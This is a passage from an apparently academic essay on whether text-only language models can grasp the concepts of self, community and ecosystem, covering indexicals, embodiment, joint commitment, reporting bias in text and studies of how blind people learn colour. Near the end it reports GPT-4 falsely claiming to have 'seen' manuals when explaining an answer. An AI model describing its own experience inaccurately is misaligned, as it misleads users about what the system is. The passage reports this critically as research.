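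Perry makes the point clearer with a mirror. Suppose he had seen his reflection at the end of the aisle, taken it for another man with a leaking sack, pointed, and said, "He is making a mess." He would have had a true belief about John Perry, but he would have sped up to catch the man he saw.

Another of Perry's examples is especially relevant to a system that learns from text. The author of a hiking guide is lost in the wilderness his book describes. He knows the best way out from every lake, but he doesn't know which lake is in front of him. Two lost campers could agree with every sentence in the book and still disagree about where they are.

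*Attitudes De Dicto and De Se* (Lewis, 1979) describes an extreme case, in which two gods know every fact about the world they both live in, but neither knows which of the two he is. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts.

Lewis treats a fact as something that rules out possible worlds. Suppose there are four ways the world might be, each with two inhabitants. Someone who knew nothing would have eight possible answers to the question "Who am I?" Each fact they learn rules out a whole world, so it can't rule out just one of that world's two inhabitants. After learning every fact, they have one world left and still two possible answers.

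4 worlds × 2 inhabitants = 8 possible answers

1 world × 2 inhabitants = 2 possible answers

So if the gods' situation is possible, knowing which god one is can't consist of knowing another fact of this kind. Lewis concludes that this knowledge is *de se*, or about oneself, and consists of ascribing a property to oneself, such as living on the tallest mountain. He suggests that the gods might be unable to tell which viewpoint is theirs because they see every part of their world equally well. Training text is a little like this, since it describes the world from millions of viewpoints, none of which belongs to the model.

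An example Lewis discusses shows how someone could get out of this situation. Rudolf Lingens, a man with amnesia, is lost in the Stanford library. He reads a detailed account of the library and even a biography of himself, but still doesn't know who or where he is. Reading helps only because he can also see what is in front of him. If he learns from the books that exactly one person is looking at such a scene, and that this person is Rudolf Lingens on the sixth floor, he can work out who and where he is.

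Perry's own solution is to distinguish what people believe from the state they are in when they believe it. Shoppers who are ready to say "I am making a mess" each believe something different, because each belief is about a different shopper. But they are all in the same kind of state, which leads them to check their own carts.

Some philosophers doubt that "I" is so special. In *The Myth of the Essential Indexical* (1990), Ruth Millikan argues that acting doesn't generally require taking account of the relation between an indexical and what it picks out. Others say that the sugar trail is an ordinary case of not realising that two names belong to one thing, as when someone doesn't know that the morning star is the evening star. In *Are There Essential Indexicals?* (2022), Perry still maintains that there are, in the sense he meant. Even if the sceptics are right, a system must somehow connect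 a description of itself to what it does next, and more description doesn't guarantee that connection.

### Whether taking part in a conversation is enough

A language model can easily learn from text that "I" means whoever is speaking or writing. To apply this rule, it also needs to distinguish its own words from everyone else's, which a conversation can help it do. Chat software labels each message by its source, so if a user writes, "You got the date wrong just now," the model can look for the mistake in the messages labelled as its own and correct it in its next reply. In the supermarket, a new state likewise led Perry to fix his own sack rather than chase somebody else. In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether models recognise their own messages and found that not every model uses the labels.

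Zakharova argues that this falls short of knowing oneself as people do. A person who feels hungry may be mistaken about the feeling, but can't sensibly wonder, "Someone is hungry all right, but is it me?" Philosophers call this immunity to error through misidentification. A model, however, may judge its own state from text it has just produced. Zakharova compares this to a woman who writes a paragraph about elephants, rereads it and decides from its muddled style that she must have been anxious. She may be right, but she could have judged a stranger's paragraph the same way.

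The labels in a conversation can also be wrong. Shanahan (2025), in *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being*, points out that anyone can edit a transcript, or have a different model continue it. A model could then take responsibility for a mistake that a person had inserted. It is safer for a model to say "I am answering you now", because saying it makes it true. But the same applies to a recording that says "I am speaking", so this kind of certainty doesn't require awareness.

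It is also unclear what a model's "I" refers to. Shanahan lists several candidates, including the trained network, the program running on a company's computers, and a single conversation. If a model outputs "I'm still learning, and our conversation will help me improve," the "I" must refer to something that outlasts the conversation. In "When I said I was happy, I was speaking figuratively," it refers only to the participant in this conversation. Shanahan thinks that users and models can switch between these uses without settling on one. For people, he says, the living body is a reasonable single answer.

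Zakharova draws a stronger conclusion, that there is no lasting subject. She relies on the philosopher Jonathan Birch, who notes that computers in different places may handle successive steps of one conversation. Only a written record connects the steps, and Birch doesn't think a record is the right kind of psychological continuity. Zakharova accepts that current systems can carry memories from one conversation to another, but doesn't think this solves the problem. But Strawson's momentary self wouldn't need to last, and Zakharova acknowledges that some philosophers would accept a subject that exists for only one step.

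Taking part in a conversation therefore seems enough for "I" to refer to something and to guide what the system does. The system would then have the concept in the first two senses, correct inference and reference, although what "I" refers to shifts more than it does for a person. Lewis's argument is a good objection to saying that a system that only stores descriptions has the concept, but a much weaker one if the system receives messages and acts on them.

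### The self as the regulation of a living body

The neurologist Antonio Damasio thinks accounts like these leave out the self's basis in the body. In *The Feeling of What Happens* (1999), he argues that the brain constantly maps the state of the body to keep things like temperature and blood chemistry within the limits needed for survival. A basic sense of self, which he calls the core self, arises when the brain also represents how something, such as a hot stove or a friend's face, is changing this state. Memory then extends the core self into an autobiographical one. If he is right, the life story depends on the body too, because a memory is mine only if the remembered event happened to the self that my body provides.

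The neuroscientist Anil Seth develops a similar view in *Being You* (2021). He argues that the brain predicts the body's internal signals, such as the heartbeat, and acts to keep them where they need to be. He thinks that emotion, and the feeling of being a self at all, are how this control feels from the inside. In an experiment he published with Keisuke Suzuki and other colleagues in 2013, people watched a virtual hand whose colour pulsed. They felt more strongly that the hand was theirs when it pulsed in time with their heartbeat. This shows that signals from inside the body affect which body parts people experience as their own, but not that having a self *consists of* regulating the body.

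Both theories face the difficulty that regulation is common. A thermostat regulates temperature, and nobody thinks it has a self. Damasio and Seth can reply that a thermostat doesn't keep itself in existence, whereas an animal that stops regulating its body dies. This is a good answer, but it means that what matters is having something to lose, which a machine might have. In 2019, Damasio and Kingson Man proposed that engineers could build robots from soft, easily damaged materials and give them the task of keeping themselves intact. They suggested that such robots might develop something like feelings.

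Damasio and Seth explain what it takes to have a self, not what it takes to understand the word. If they are right, a language model lacks the concept in the fourth sense, knowing the thing from one's own case. It could still work out what follows when somebody says, "I haven't eaten since yesterday."

### Walking together and keeping promises

Other philosophers think a self needs other people more than it needs a particular kind of body. In *The Intercepted Self*, Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou describe a relational self, which a person develops through dealings with other people, such as parents, friends and colleagues. They argue that an AI assistant, unlike a human assistant, has no position of its own among other people and exists only in relation to its user's position. Their claim concerns belonging to a community, which requires more than being near other people.

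In 1990, the philosopher Margaret Gilbert compared two ways of walking side by side. If Jack and Sue just happen to be walking along a road next to each other, Sue has no right to complain when Jack speeds up. But if they are out for a walk *together* and Jack strides ahead, she can fairly tell him to slow down, and he owes her some explanation if he decides to go home. Gilbert argues that in the second case each has openly shown that they are ready to walk as a pair, and both know this, which creates a joint commitment that neither can cancel alone. Private wishes wouldn't be enough, since two strangers might each secretly hope that the other will keep pace. Gilbert thinks that larger social groups are held together in the same way.

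John Searle also thought that people can intend things as a "we". When it starts to rain in a park, people may all run to the same shelter, each for their own reasons. Dancers in an outdoor ballet could make the same movements, but they would be acting together. Such shared intentions allow people to give things what Searle calls status functions, which the things couldn't have through their physical features alone. A wall that has crumbled into a line of stones can still serve as a border if people continue to treat it as one. Banknotes, marriages and village councils also depend on people continuing to treat them as such.

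Neither account makes the body central. Jack and Sue could commit themselves by letter to writing a book together. Searle held that a brain kept alive in a vat could have a "we" intention, though it might be mistaken about whether anyone else was taking part. Both accounts also describe rules about who owes what to whom. People often discuss these rules, which should help a system that learns from text work out what follows when someone breaks an agreement.

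Wittgenstein offers a better case that meaning depends on a shared life. He imagined a builder and an assistant who use only a few words. When the builder calls "Slab!", the assistant brings a slab. The word gets its meaning from its role in the work, and he said that to imagine a language is to imagine a form of life. On this view, a transcript of the building site contains the calls without the activity that gives them meaning. Özdil (2026) uses this idea, among others, to argue that language models can't genuinely imply anything beyond what they literally state.

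But people now do many shared activities almost entirely in writing, such as negotiating contracts and fixing software, and models can take part. Shanahan also points out that people in every culture have talked about ghosts, angels and gods, so human languages have long had a place for beings without bodies. Wittgenstein's argument is therefore stronger for "neighbour" or "harvest supper" than for "co-author".

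An opinion column in Communications of the ACM makes the more specific objection that a promise is an event in a relationship, so predicting the words of a promise is different from making one. According to the column, a language model can't make commitments because it has no concerns of its own, no body with which to carry out future actions, and no feelings about letting someone down. The column adds that when a model causes harm, people blame its designers. In a similar case, an airline's chatbot wrongly told a customer he could claim a refund. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but in 2024 a Canadian tribunal disagreed and made the airline pay.

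The fact that nobody can hold such a system to a promise doesn't by itself exclude it from a community, because babies and people with advanced dementia belong to communities and nobody can hold them to a promise either. One could reply that they are members because others care for them, and because babies will later take on commitments. Few people would say either about a chatbot. So the objection may still show that a chatbot can't have the kind of membership that Jack and Sue have, in which each can make demands on the other.

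Even being held to a promise doesn't require a body. People can hold a company to its promises because it still exists when they fall due, keeps records, employs people to do the work and has money to lose. An ordinary chat assistant does badly by these standards. If its "I" refers to a single conversation, whatever made the promise may no longer exist when the promise falls due. A software agent with a lasting identity, a memory and a deposit to forfeit would meet most of the conditions that a company meets. It might still not care about keeping its word, which is the subject of the column's other argument, but companies don't care either, except through the people in them.

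Belonging to a community is different from having the concept of one. A toddler belongs to a village without having the concept. An anthropologist can understand how a village works, including debts and feuds that some villagers have forgotten, without being a member. But the anthropologist does belong to some community, and may be using that experience to understand this one. A text-only model has no such experience. This resembles Harnad's problem of learning a language from a dictionary alone, except that relations between people are much easier to put into words than the look of water. Not belonging to any community therefore seems a serious obstacle to knowing from experience what it is like to be relied on or shut out, but only a modest obstacle to drawing the right conclusions about communities.

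### Whether anyone perceives an ecosystem

The word "ecosystem" first appeared in print in a 1935 article by the botanist Arthur Tansley. Some of his colleagues described a forest as a kind of giant organism, and he wanted a term that didn't imply this. He defined an ecosystem as "the whole system (in the sense of physics)" made up of the organisms in a place and the physical conditions around them, such as soil and climate. A marsh ecosystem includes water and minerals as well as frogs. Tansley also said that ecosystems overlap and affect one another, and that scientists partly decide where one ends so that they can study it.

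The psychologist James Gibson argued in *The Ecological Approach to Visual Perception* (1979) that animals perceive affordances, the things an environment offers a particular animal, good or bad. The surface of a pond affords walking to a pond skater but not to a dog. William Warren tested the idea in 1984 by asking short and tall people which stairs they could climb without using their hands. Both groups put the limit at a step about 0.88 times their own leg length, which is 66 centimetres for someone with 75-centimetre legs and 79 for someone with 90-centimetre legs. People seem to see a stair partly in terms of their own bodies.

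If learning about an environment means learning its affordances, a being without a body has none of its own to learn. In *The Perception of the Environment* (2000), the anthropologist Tim Ingold builds on Gibson to argue that people come to know a place by living and moving about in it. When Ingold was a child, his father, an expert on fungi, took him on country walks, showed him what grew there and had him smell and sometimes taste it. Ingold says his father was training him to notice things more than passing on information. He also compares two explanations of why a caribou that notices a hunter often stops and looks straight at him. Biologists say stopping helps caribou when wolves chase them, while Cree hunters say the animal is offering itself. For Ingold, the hunters' account expresses a sensitivity to animals that comes from years of hunting them.

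Nobody perceives an ecosystem. People see reeds, smell mud and hear frogs, but they don't see nitrogen moving from the soil into a stream. At Hubbard Brook in New Hampshire, researchers cut down all the trees in one small valley in the winter of 1965–66, kept them from growing back, and measured the water that flowed out. The concentration of nitrate in the stream soon rose to about forty times normal. A hunter who had spent his life in the valley couldn't have learned this by looking. The researchers learned it from gauges and chemical tests, and everyone else learned it by reading their reports.

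Ecologists had to go to Hubbard Brook and decide where to put the gauges. This shows that someone must have contact with the place, but not that everyone who has the concept must. A student who has never visited New Hampshire can understand the result. In *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, Koch argues, similarly to Mandelkern and Linzen, that language models can inherit reference from other speakers. If so, a model can refer to Hubbard Brook because researchers named it and others passed the name on.

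Gibson and Ingold give good reasons to think that bodies matter to knowing one's *surroundings*, but Tansley's "ecosystem" is more theoretical, and reasoning correctly about it may depend less on having a body than it does for the other two concepts. But people's ordinary ideas of a marsh or a forest mix the theory with what they have seen, smelled and eaten there, so a model that learned only the theory would organise the concept differently from most people.

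Perry's lost hiker also shows that knowing about a place is different from knowing that one is in it. A model may be able to state every published fact about a river while running in a data centre cooled by water from that river. The machinery then depends on an ecosystem, as a person does. But the model couldn't learn from its training text which river this is, and it wouldn't feel anything if the river ran dry.

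The table lists what each concept demands under each of the four senses.

| Sense | Self | Community | Ecosystem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using the word correctly in inference | Knowing that "I" means the speaker, and what follows from what speakers report about themselves | Knowing who owes what to whom, and what follows when someone breaks an agreement | Knowing how organisms, water and soil affect one another, and how a change in one spreads |
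| Referring to the real thing | Producing the sentence, and being able to distinguish one's own words from other people's | For a named group, a chain of speakers leading back to it; for "we", being part of the group | For a named place, a chain of speakers leading back to it; for "this marsh", some present link to the place |
| Organising the concept as people do | Giving the body, memories and relationships the importance that a particular group of people gives them | Treating the same groups as typical, and the same obligations as central, as a particular group of people does | Combining the scientific theory with what people notice, use and avoid in a place |
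| Knowing the thing from one's own case | For Strawson, a moment of experience; for Damasio and Seth, a living body to regulate | Having made commitments to others and relied on theirs, and minding when someone breaks one | Having needs that a place can meet or fail to meet, and feeling the difference |

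## What written text leaves out

A text-only model learns about debts between neighbours, or about what drought does to a marsh, only from what people have written. People write to tell one another things, and they skip what the reader already knows. Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, use the term reporting bias for the resulting gap between how often things happen and how often people write about them.

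### Why black sheep outnumber white ones in print

Suppose that a region has 950 white sheep and 50 black ones, and that writers mention each sheep once. They give the colour of a white sheep 2% of the time and the colour of a black sheep 80% of the time. (These are made-up numbers.)

"white sheep": 950 × 0.02 = 19 mentions

"black sheep": 50 × 0.80 = 40 mentions

Someone who learned about sheep by counting these phrases would conclude that 40 out of 59, or about 68%, are black, when the true figure is 5%. Ten times as much text would give 400 mentions of black sheep and 190 of other sheep, which leads to the same wrong answer. Anyone who knew the two reporting rates could divide by them to recover the true numbers, 50 black sheep and 950 others, but no one can work out the rates from the counts alone.

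Real English is more lopsided than this. The computer scientist Hal Daumé reports in a blog post, *language bias and black sheep* (2016), that "black sheep" outnumbers "white sheep" by about 25 to 1 in English, 12 to 1 in German and 3 to 1 in French. In Korean, "white sheep" is more common, by 1.5 to 1. Many of the English mentions refer to films, and a black sheep is also a disgraced relative, so some of the excess has little to do with farming. The bias doesn't always favour the unusual, either. Gordon and Van Durme found more mentions of brown hair than of red, so a learner can't assume that whatever people mention less is normal.

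In about a trillion words of web text collected around 2006, "murdered" appeared almost four times as often as "breathed" and seven times as often as "blinked". People wrote about somebody's eyes nearly 400 times as often as about somebody's spleen. Plane crashes got more than twice as many mentions as motorcycle crashes, although in the United States that year a motorcycle was about 650 times as likely as a plane to crash per mile travelled.

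Gordon and Van Durme attribute these omissions to two habits. Writers leave out what readers can infer, and they write about what they care about. A report of forest fires in California will cover the homes destroyed and the people killed, but probably not the deer and chipmunks. This example is only an illustration, but it suggests a particular problem for "ecosystem", because the omitted animals are part of what the word means.

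### Whether language models can correct for the bias

Colour is convenient to test because researchers can ask people what colour things are and compare their answers with text. In *The World of an Octopus*, Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) had people rate how often 521 common objects come in each of 11 colours. In Google's collection of digitised books, "green banana" was more than four times as frequent as "yellow banana". Writers put a colour word directly before the names of things with one typical colour, such as carrots, in 5.6% of mentions, compared with about 20% for things that come in any colour, such as shirts and cars.

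The language models of the time did no better than the counts. For objects with one typical colour, choosing the colour word that most often came before the object's name was right 43.9% of the time. RoBERTa, the most accurate text-only model on these objects, was right 42.9% of the time. Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, had found more mixed results for actions and events. Models partly made up for how rarely text mentions common ones, but they also overestimated the likelihood of very rare ones.

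Much larger models gave a different result. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, gave the colour test to GPT-3 and Google's PaLM. After five worked examples, the largest versions got 82% and 81% of the single-colour objects right. As the models grew, their answers agreed more closely with people's judgements, while their agreement with the phrase counts levelled off or fell. This is good evidence against the idea that a model trained on text can only repeat the text's imbalances. But the counts covered only neighbouring words and came from books rather than the models' training text. Some longer passages may have stated the colours outright.

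A model might still learn that sheep are white from text that keeps mentioning black ones, because text also contains clues to what writers take for granted. Gordon and Van Durme had already listed kinds of sentence that provide such clues. "Both my legs hurt" implies that people normally have two legs. "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses usually do. Readers of Daumé's post found similar clues about sheep. One searched the web and got 64 results for "most sheep are white" and 2 for "most sheep are black", neither of which claimed that most sheep are black. Another, the computer scientist Adam Kalai, checked word2vec vectors trained on news and found "sheep" closer to "white" than to "black".

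Clues like these exist for community and ecosystem too. "Nobody even came round when the roof blew off" implies that neighbours are expected to help, and "the frogs were silent that spring" implies that frogs normally call in spring. *Learning to See Before Seeing* (2025) describes text-only models that have learned enough about the visual world to write programs that draw scenes. So a fact can be learnable even if nobody states it, provided that writers know it and their writing reflects it.

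Models have done less well on recent, harder tests. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge*, wrote 1,400 multiple-choice questions about colour, shape, sound, touch, taste and smell. One question is whether your elbows are higher or lower than your hips when you stand with your hands behind your back. People scored 86% and the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 69%. Guessing would score 25%. Four models built by training text-only models further on images beat the originals by an average of only 2.3 percentage points. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may do better, but the small gain suggests that a lack of images wasn't the main problem.

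Even models trained on pictures as well as words can get colours wrong. In *Human-AI Perceptual Alignment by Playing Hues and Cues* (2026), such models chose from a grid of colours and, like people, picked yellow for "banana" and orange for "pumpkin". But they defaulted to the same square of blue for both "apple" and "toad".

A model can answer a question wrongly because it fails to use a fact it has learned. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, gave 12 models everyday problems with an unstated requirement and some distracting numbers. For example, anyone deciding whether to walk to a car wash has to remember that the car must get there too. The models often missed such requirements, but in many of the cases that the researchers followed up, they could supply the relevant fact once the misleading problem was removed.

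### What people leave out of captions until someone asks

Pictures also have a reporting bias. Daumé notes that photographers take a great many pictures of black sheep. Still, networks trained on pictures learn what is typical. In *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders*, Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva (2026) showed image networks grey versions of photographs and tested whether a simple classifier could read an object's usual colour from the networks' internal activity. For the largest version of one network, trained without captions, the classifier was right 48% of the time, compared with 14% for always guessing the most common colour.

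Image captions rarely say where things are in relation to one another, what is absent from the picture, or what happened before and after it. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) estimates that only about 0.1% of the captions in one very large web collection describe spatial relations. The paper compares 32 versions of a model that matches pictures with captions, and finds that larger networks and more data brought almost no improvement in handling these kinds of information. The best commercial models tested, from 2024, had nearly mastered "left of" and "under" but answered at most 65% of questions about negation correctly, while people answered all of them correctly.

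Researchers asked people to caption the same 100 photographs under different instructions. With ordinary instructions, 2 captions in 100 used a negation and 2 mentioned what came before or after. When the instructions asked for these things, the numbers rose to 52 and 44. People could easily put this information into words, but had seen no reason to until they were asked.

These omissions matter for ecosystems because understanding one requires knowing what order things come in and what is absent. Someone captioning a photograph of a pond is unlikely to mention that it has no frogs, though an ecologist would want to know. Kamath and colleagues also found these omissions in captions written by GPT-4, so developers who train new models on the output of old ones may be passing them on.

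### Skills, spoken knowledge and the lives of other animals

Asking people what they know doesn't work when they can't put it into words. Cyclists stay upright by turning towards the side they are falling to, more sharply the further they lean and the slower they are going. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi pointed out that they follow this rule even though almost none of them could state it. A language model can learn the rule because Polanyi wrote it down, but nobody learns to ride by reading it.

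The sociologist Harry Collins found something similar in laboratories. In the early 1970s he studied British scientists who were trying to copy a new kind of laser. None succeeded using written sources alone, and all who succeeded had been in contact with someone who already had a working laser. Some of what they learned this way was detail that could be written down once someone noticed it. For example, early builders kept one wire short without realising that it mattered. "Tacit knowledge" therefore covers both facts that people haven't noticed they rely on, which they may write down later, and bodily skills, which a description can't convey.

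Languages also differ in what they make easy to say. Trott cites research showing that English speakers name smells less consistently than they name what they see, while the Jahai, a hunter-gatherer people, are equally consistent at both. English text may therefore be a poor source on the smell of a marsh, even though language in general can describe smells. Faces seem harder to describe. Trott says he has never read a description that really fits a face, unless it compares the face with one he already knows. People recognise their neighbours mostly by details like these, very few of which get into print.

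Other knowledge is easy to put into words, but people pass it on by talking. In the 1990s the researcher Henry Huntington was interviewing Alaska Native elders about beluga whales when they began to talk about beavers. They explained that beavers were damming the streams where salmon spawn, which affected the fish that belugas eat. The concept of an ecosystem consists of relations like this one, which was written down because Huntington let the elders keep talking.

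Nobody knows how much similar knowledge remains unwritten. Rodrigo Cámara-Leret and Jordi Bascompte gathered about 12,500 medicinal uses of plants for 236 Indigenous languages and reported in 2021 that more than three-quarters were known in only one of those languages. They worked from written records, so their figure can't measure what is missing, but it suggests that when a small community's knowledge goes unrecorded, text from elsewhere is unlikely to fill the gap. Some communities also choose to keep certain knowledge to themselves, and outsiders write much of the text about them.

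The experience of other organisms reaches text only through human description. The biologist Jakob von Uexküll used the word *Umwelt* for the world as a particular animal perceives it. Vallego (2026), in *AI world models, ecolinguistics, and ecosophical prediction*, repeats Uexküll's example of the tick, which responds to the smell of a mammal's sweat, the warmth of its blood and the feel of its hair, and to nothing else in the meadow. A model can learn these three signals from a sentence. It can't learn what they are like for the tick, if they are like anything, but neither can a person, because having a human body gives no access to a tick's experience. People do have the advantage of being able to watch a tick or run a new experiment.

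### Words that hide animals and habitats

Even writing about nature can obscure living things. A fishery report may measure "stocks" in tonnes without mentioning individual fish. The linguist Arran Stibbe calls this erasure. In *Ecolinguistics* (2015), he distinguishes between texts that omit living things entirely, texts that replace them with something distorted, and texts that leave only a faint trace of them. Vallego argues that language models inherit such omissions, along with metaphors that present nature as a resource. He wants developers to train systems on chemical signals and animal sounds as well, though he accepts that people would still choose the sensors.

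Stibbe's close reading of selected texts can show that erasure happens, but not how common it is across the text that models learn from. Vallego doesn't test whether models' answers show the effects of erasure. The psychologists Selin Kesebir and Pelin Kesebir reported in 2017 that words for nature, including the names of trees, flowers and birds, had become less frequent since the 1950s in English-language fiction, song lyrics and film plots. Words for human-made surroundings showed no similar decline. These findings show that writers mention nature less, but not that their wording hides it or that a model learns less as a result.

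Erasure may have little effect on a model's reasoning, because the training text also includes field guides and veterinary manuals. A model that has learned from these too can explain that a tonne of cod is a few hundred animals, although much less is written about some other species. Erasure seems more likely to affect which features a model most readily associates with a concept, such as whether it links "cod" first to a price or to a predator.

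### Rare, missing, or not information at all

People who say that text "leaves something out" may mean any of three things, and each would need a different remedy.

| | Self | Community | Ecosystem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present but rare | That people breathe and blink all day | That neighbours expect a greeting | That a particular pond has no frogs |
| Missing | A memory that someone never told anyone | A rule that elders have only ever passed on in speech | The nitrate level of a stream that nobody has tested |
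| Not information | Being the one who is hungry | Minding whether a friend keeps a promise | Needing the river to keep flowing |

If information is present in text but rare, a better learner may find it, as GPT-3 did with colours, or developers can ask people to write more of it down. Information that is missing altogether has to be collected by interviewing people or taking measurements. A model can sometimes make a good guess from what it has, but the guess may lack detail. In 1964, an ecologist who had read everything about forests might have expected felling to raise the nitrate in the stream at Hubbard Brook, but could not have learned from books how large the rise would be.

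Neither remedy gives the model a stake in anything. A model can learn from text, in great detail, what a drought does to a farmer, but it loses nothing when the rain fails. If a concept requires having something to lose, as enactivists think, more training text wouldn't be enough and the system itself would have to change.

Experiences such as the smell of mud are harder to classify. In 1982 the philosopher Frank Jackson imagined Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. Jackson argued that she learns a new fact when she first sees something red. David Lewis replied that she gains abilities, such as recognising and imagining red, but no information. On Jackson's view the smell of mud includes a fact that no text can state, while on Lewis's it belongs in the last row of the table. Jackson later gave up his view.

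## Evidence from people who lack a sense, a language or contact with nature

Jackson's Mary is imaginary, but many real people have learned about colour without seeing it. Others have grown up without a language, without a sense of touch, or with little contact with wild plants and animals. Psychologists compare these people with others who had the sense, language or contact with nature that they lacked. If both groups form much the same concept, what the first group lacked isn't necessary for it, at least in people who have everything else.

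All evidence of this kind is limited because every person in these studies had a living body, some working senses and other people around them. A blind person may manage without sight because touch and company make up for it, but a text-only model has neither. These studies are therefore better evidence of what language adds to a human life than of what it can do alone.

### What people born blind know about animals

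In the 1980s, Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman found that Kelli, a blind four-year-old, knew that people can perceive colours only with their eyes. This contradicted the seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke, who argued that no amount of explanation could make a blind person understand colour. On his view, a blind person who had learned that marigolds are "yellow" might think the word described the flowers' texture.

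Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, tested 20 adults blind from birth and 20 sighted adults of similar age and education. Participants sorted cards with the names of 30 animals into piles, by shape, then by skin texture, then by colour. For each pair of animals, the researchers calculated how often people put them in the same pile, and then correlated the two groups' results. A correlation of 1 would mean both groups ranked the pairs in the same order.

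The researchers also measured how easily sighted people could put each feature into words. The score was the chance that two randomly picked descriptions of an animal's pile share a word. If four people call a pile "white" and a fifth calls it "pale", the score is (4×3 + 1×0) / (5×4) = 0.6.

| Feature | How easily sighted people describe it | Correlation between blind and sighted groups |
|---|---|---|
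| Shape | 0.11 | 0.81 |
| Skin texture | 0.17 | 0.77 |
| Colour | 0.47 | 0.35 |

Blind people did worst on animals' colour, even though colour is the easiest feature to describe. They should have done best on it if they learned what animals look like mainly by remembering descriptions. Kim and colleagues think that blind people instead infer an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it is. Anyone who knows that flamingos are birds can infer that they have feathers, but not that they are pink.

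The mistakes fit this explanation. Half of the blind participants said that hippos have fur, as most land mammals do. When asked which of a parrot, a giraffe and an ostrich differs most in shape, most sighted participants chose the parrot, while most blind participants chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird. Inference was sometimes more accurate than sight. More than half of the blind participants correctly said that sharks have scales, which are too fine to see easily, while most sighted participants said skin.

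Kim and colleagues can't fully rule out another explanation, which Locke suggested. Blind people know shapes by touch, so they can connect "round" to something they have felt, but "white" only to other words. If this is why they did better on shape, the result is less encouraging for text-only models, which can neither see nor touch.

Two of the tasks are more closely related to the concept of an ecosystem. When people sorted animals by habitat, blind and sighted participants agreed with each other as well as sighted people did among themselves. But blind participants agreed noticeably less with the sighted group about what animals eat, which surprised the researchers. Sight may help people learn about food webs, perhaps by letting them watch animals feed, even though diet is easy to describe and isn't a matter of appearance, but the study wasn't designed to test this.

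More recent work also finds the largest differences for animals. In *Gestural and verbal evidence of conceptual representation differences*, Mamus, Speed and colleagues (2025) asked 30 people blind from birth or early childhood, and a sighted comparison group, to convey words with silent gestures and to list features of the things named. The blind participants gestured less often than the sighted for animals and for objects that people don't handle, but just as often for objects that people do handle. They also listed fewer perceptual features for animals.

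### Whether word statistics explain what blind people know

Lewis, Zettersten and Lupyan (2019), in *Distributional semantics as a source of visual knowledge*, doubted that inference alone explains what blind people know about how animals look. Using word vectors learned from text, of the same type as word2vec, they measured how close the animal names were to one another and to words such as "feathers" and "scales". The distances partly matched both blind and sighted people's judgements of shape, texture and colour. They also reflected which animals are related, so even if blind people do infer that an animal has feathers because it is a bird, they could have learned which animals are birds from patterns of word use.

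Kim, Elli and Bedny's *Reply to Lewis et al* (2019) accepts that language is a key source of this knowledge. But it points out that on every feature, blind and sighted people agreed more with each other than with the word vectors. The vectors also led to mistakes that no participant made, such as giving goldfish feathers.

Markus Ostarek and colleagues raised a different objection, that sighted people's talk about animal colours is misleading. In film and television subtitles, "elephant" occurs near "white", "pink" and "blue" more often than near "gray". This is the black sheep problem again, but blind people mostly avoid it. Kim, Elli and Bedny's *Reply to Ostarek et al* (2019) shows that blind people naming the colours of animals were still more likely to give the usual colour than an unusual one. They apparently understand that people mention that a crow is white *because* crows are normally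 black.

This dispute was about how people learn, and the word vectors in it are now very outdated. Larger language models can correctly state many of the individual facts that blind people miss. Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025), in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, note that GPT-4 gives the right colours even for aardvarks and axolotls. Blind people have read far less text than GPT-4 was trained on and can't remember it all, so it makes sense for them to rely more on inference. A model with a huge store of facts could give the same answers as blind people without reasoning as they do.

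### Knowing why things have their colours

In 2021 Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and colleagues asked 20 people born blind and 19 sighted people about the colours of everyday things. According to Barratt (2021), in *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly*, only half of the blind participants said bananas are yellow, compared with nearly all the sighted ones. But both groups thought that two bananas, or two stop signs, would probably be the same colour, and that two books might well differ in colour.

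The researchers then described invented objects on an imaginary island, such as green gems that the islanders use for power. Participants guessed whether the next object of the same sort would have the same colour. The two groups again answered alike, even though nobody could have seen or read about these objects. They expected natural things of the same sort to share a colour, and manufactured things to share one only if the colour served a purpose.

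Blind participants could also give a sensible reason for a colour they had wrong. Indiana Public Media's *How Blind and Sighted People Understand Color* (2022) gives the example of a participant who thought that polar bears were black and explained that this would help them absorb heat. (Polar bears do have black skin under their fur.) Someone like this understands well what colour does in the world, despite never having seen it. Language can evidently teach the causal part of a concept, which is the part that "ecosystem" depends on most.

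Hauptman and colleagues asked 19 adults born blind, 59 sighted adults and GPT-4 to guess how many colours various objects would have. The objects came in 30 pairs of similar shape. In each pair, having many colours would help one object serve its purpose, such as a book of fairy tales, but would be useless or distracting on the other, such as an instruction manual. Both groups of people and GPT-4 guessed more colours for the objects that would benefit from them.

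On closer comparison, a sighted person's answers had an average correlation of 0.72 with those of a separate sighted group, while a blind person's had an average correlation of 0.59. GPT-4's answers had a correlation of about 0.5 with those of each group. The researchers also looked at how many more colours each group gave to one object in a pair than to the other. By this measure, GPT-4 matched blind people (0.60) better than sighted people (0.23). GPT-4 and blind people may both lack something that sighted people get from looking at books, but with only 30 pairs, some of the gap could be due to chance.

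When GPT-4 was asked to explain its answer about the manual, it began, "Most I've seen usually have a base color". Sighted participants referred to their experience in much the same way, but truthfully. Blind participants instead talked about purposes, such as making the manual easy to find among other booklets. GPT-4 reasoned sensibly about manuals but described itself falsely, so its answer is evidence of competence with the concept of a manual and a failure with the concept of self.

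This version of GPT-4 accepted only text, but OpenAI stated in 2023 that it had the same training as the version that could read images, and that this training used both text and images. Hauptman and colleagues describe it as trained only on text, so the comparison with blind people is less exact than it appears.

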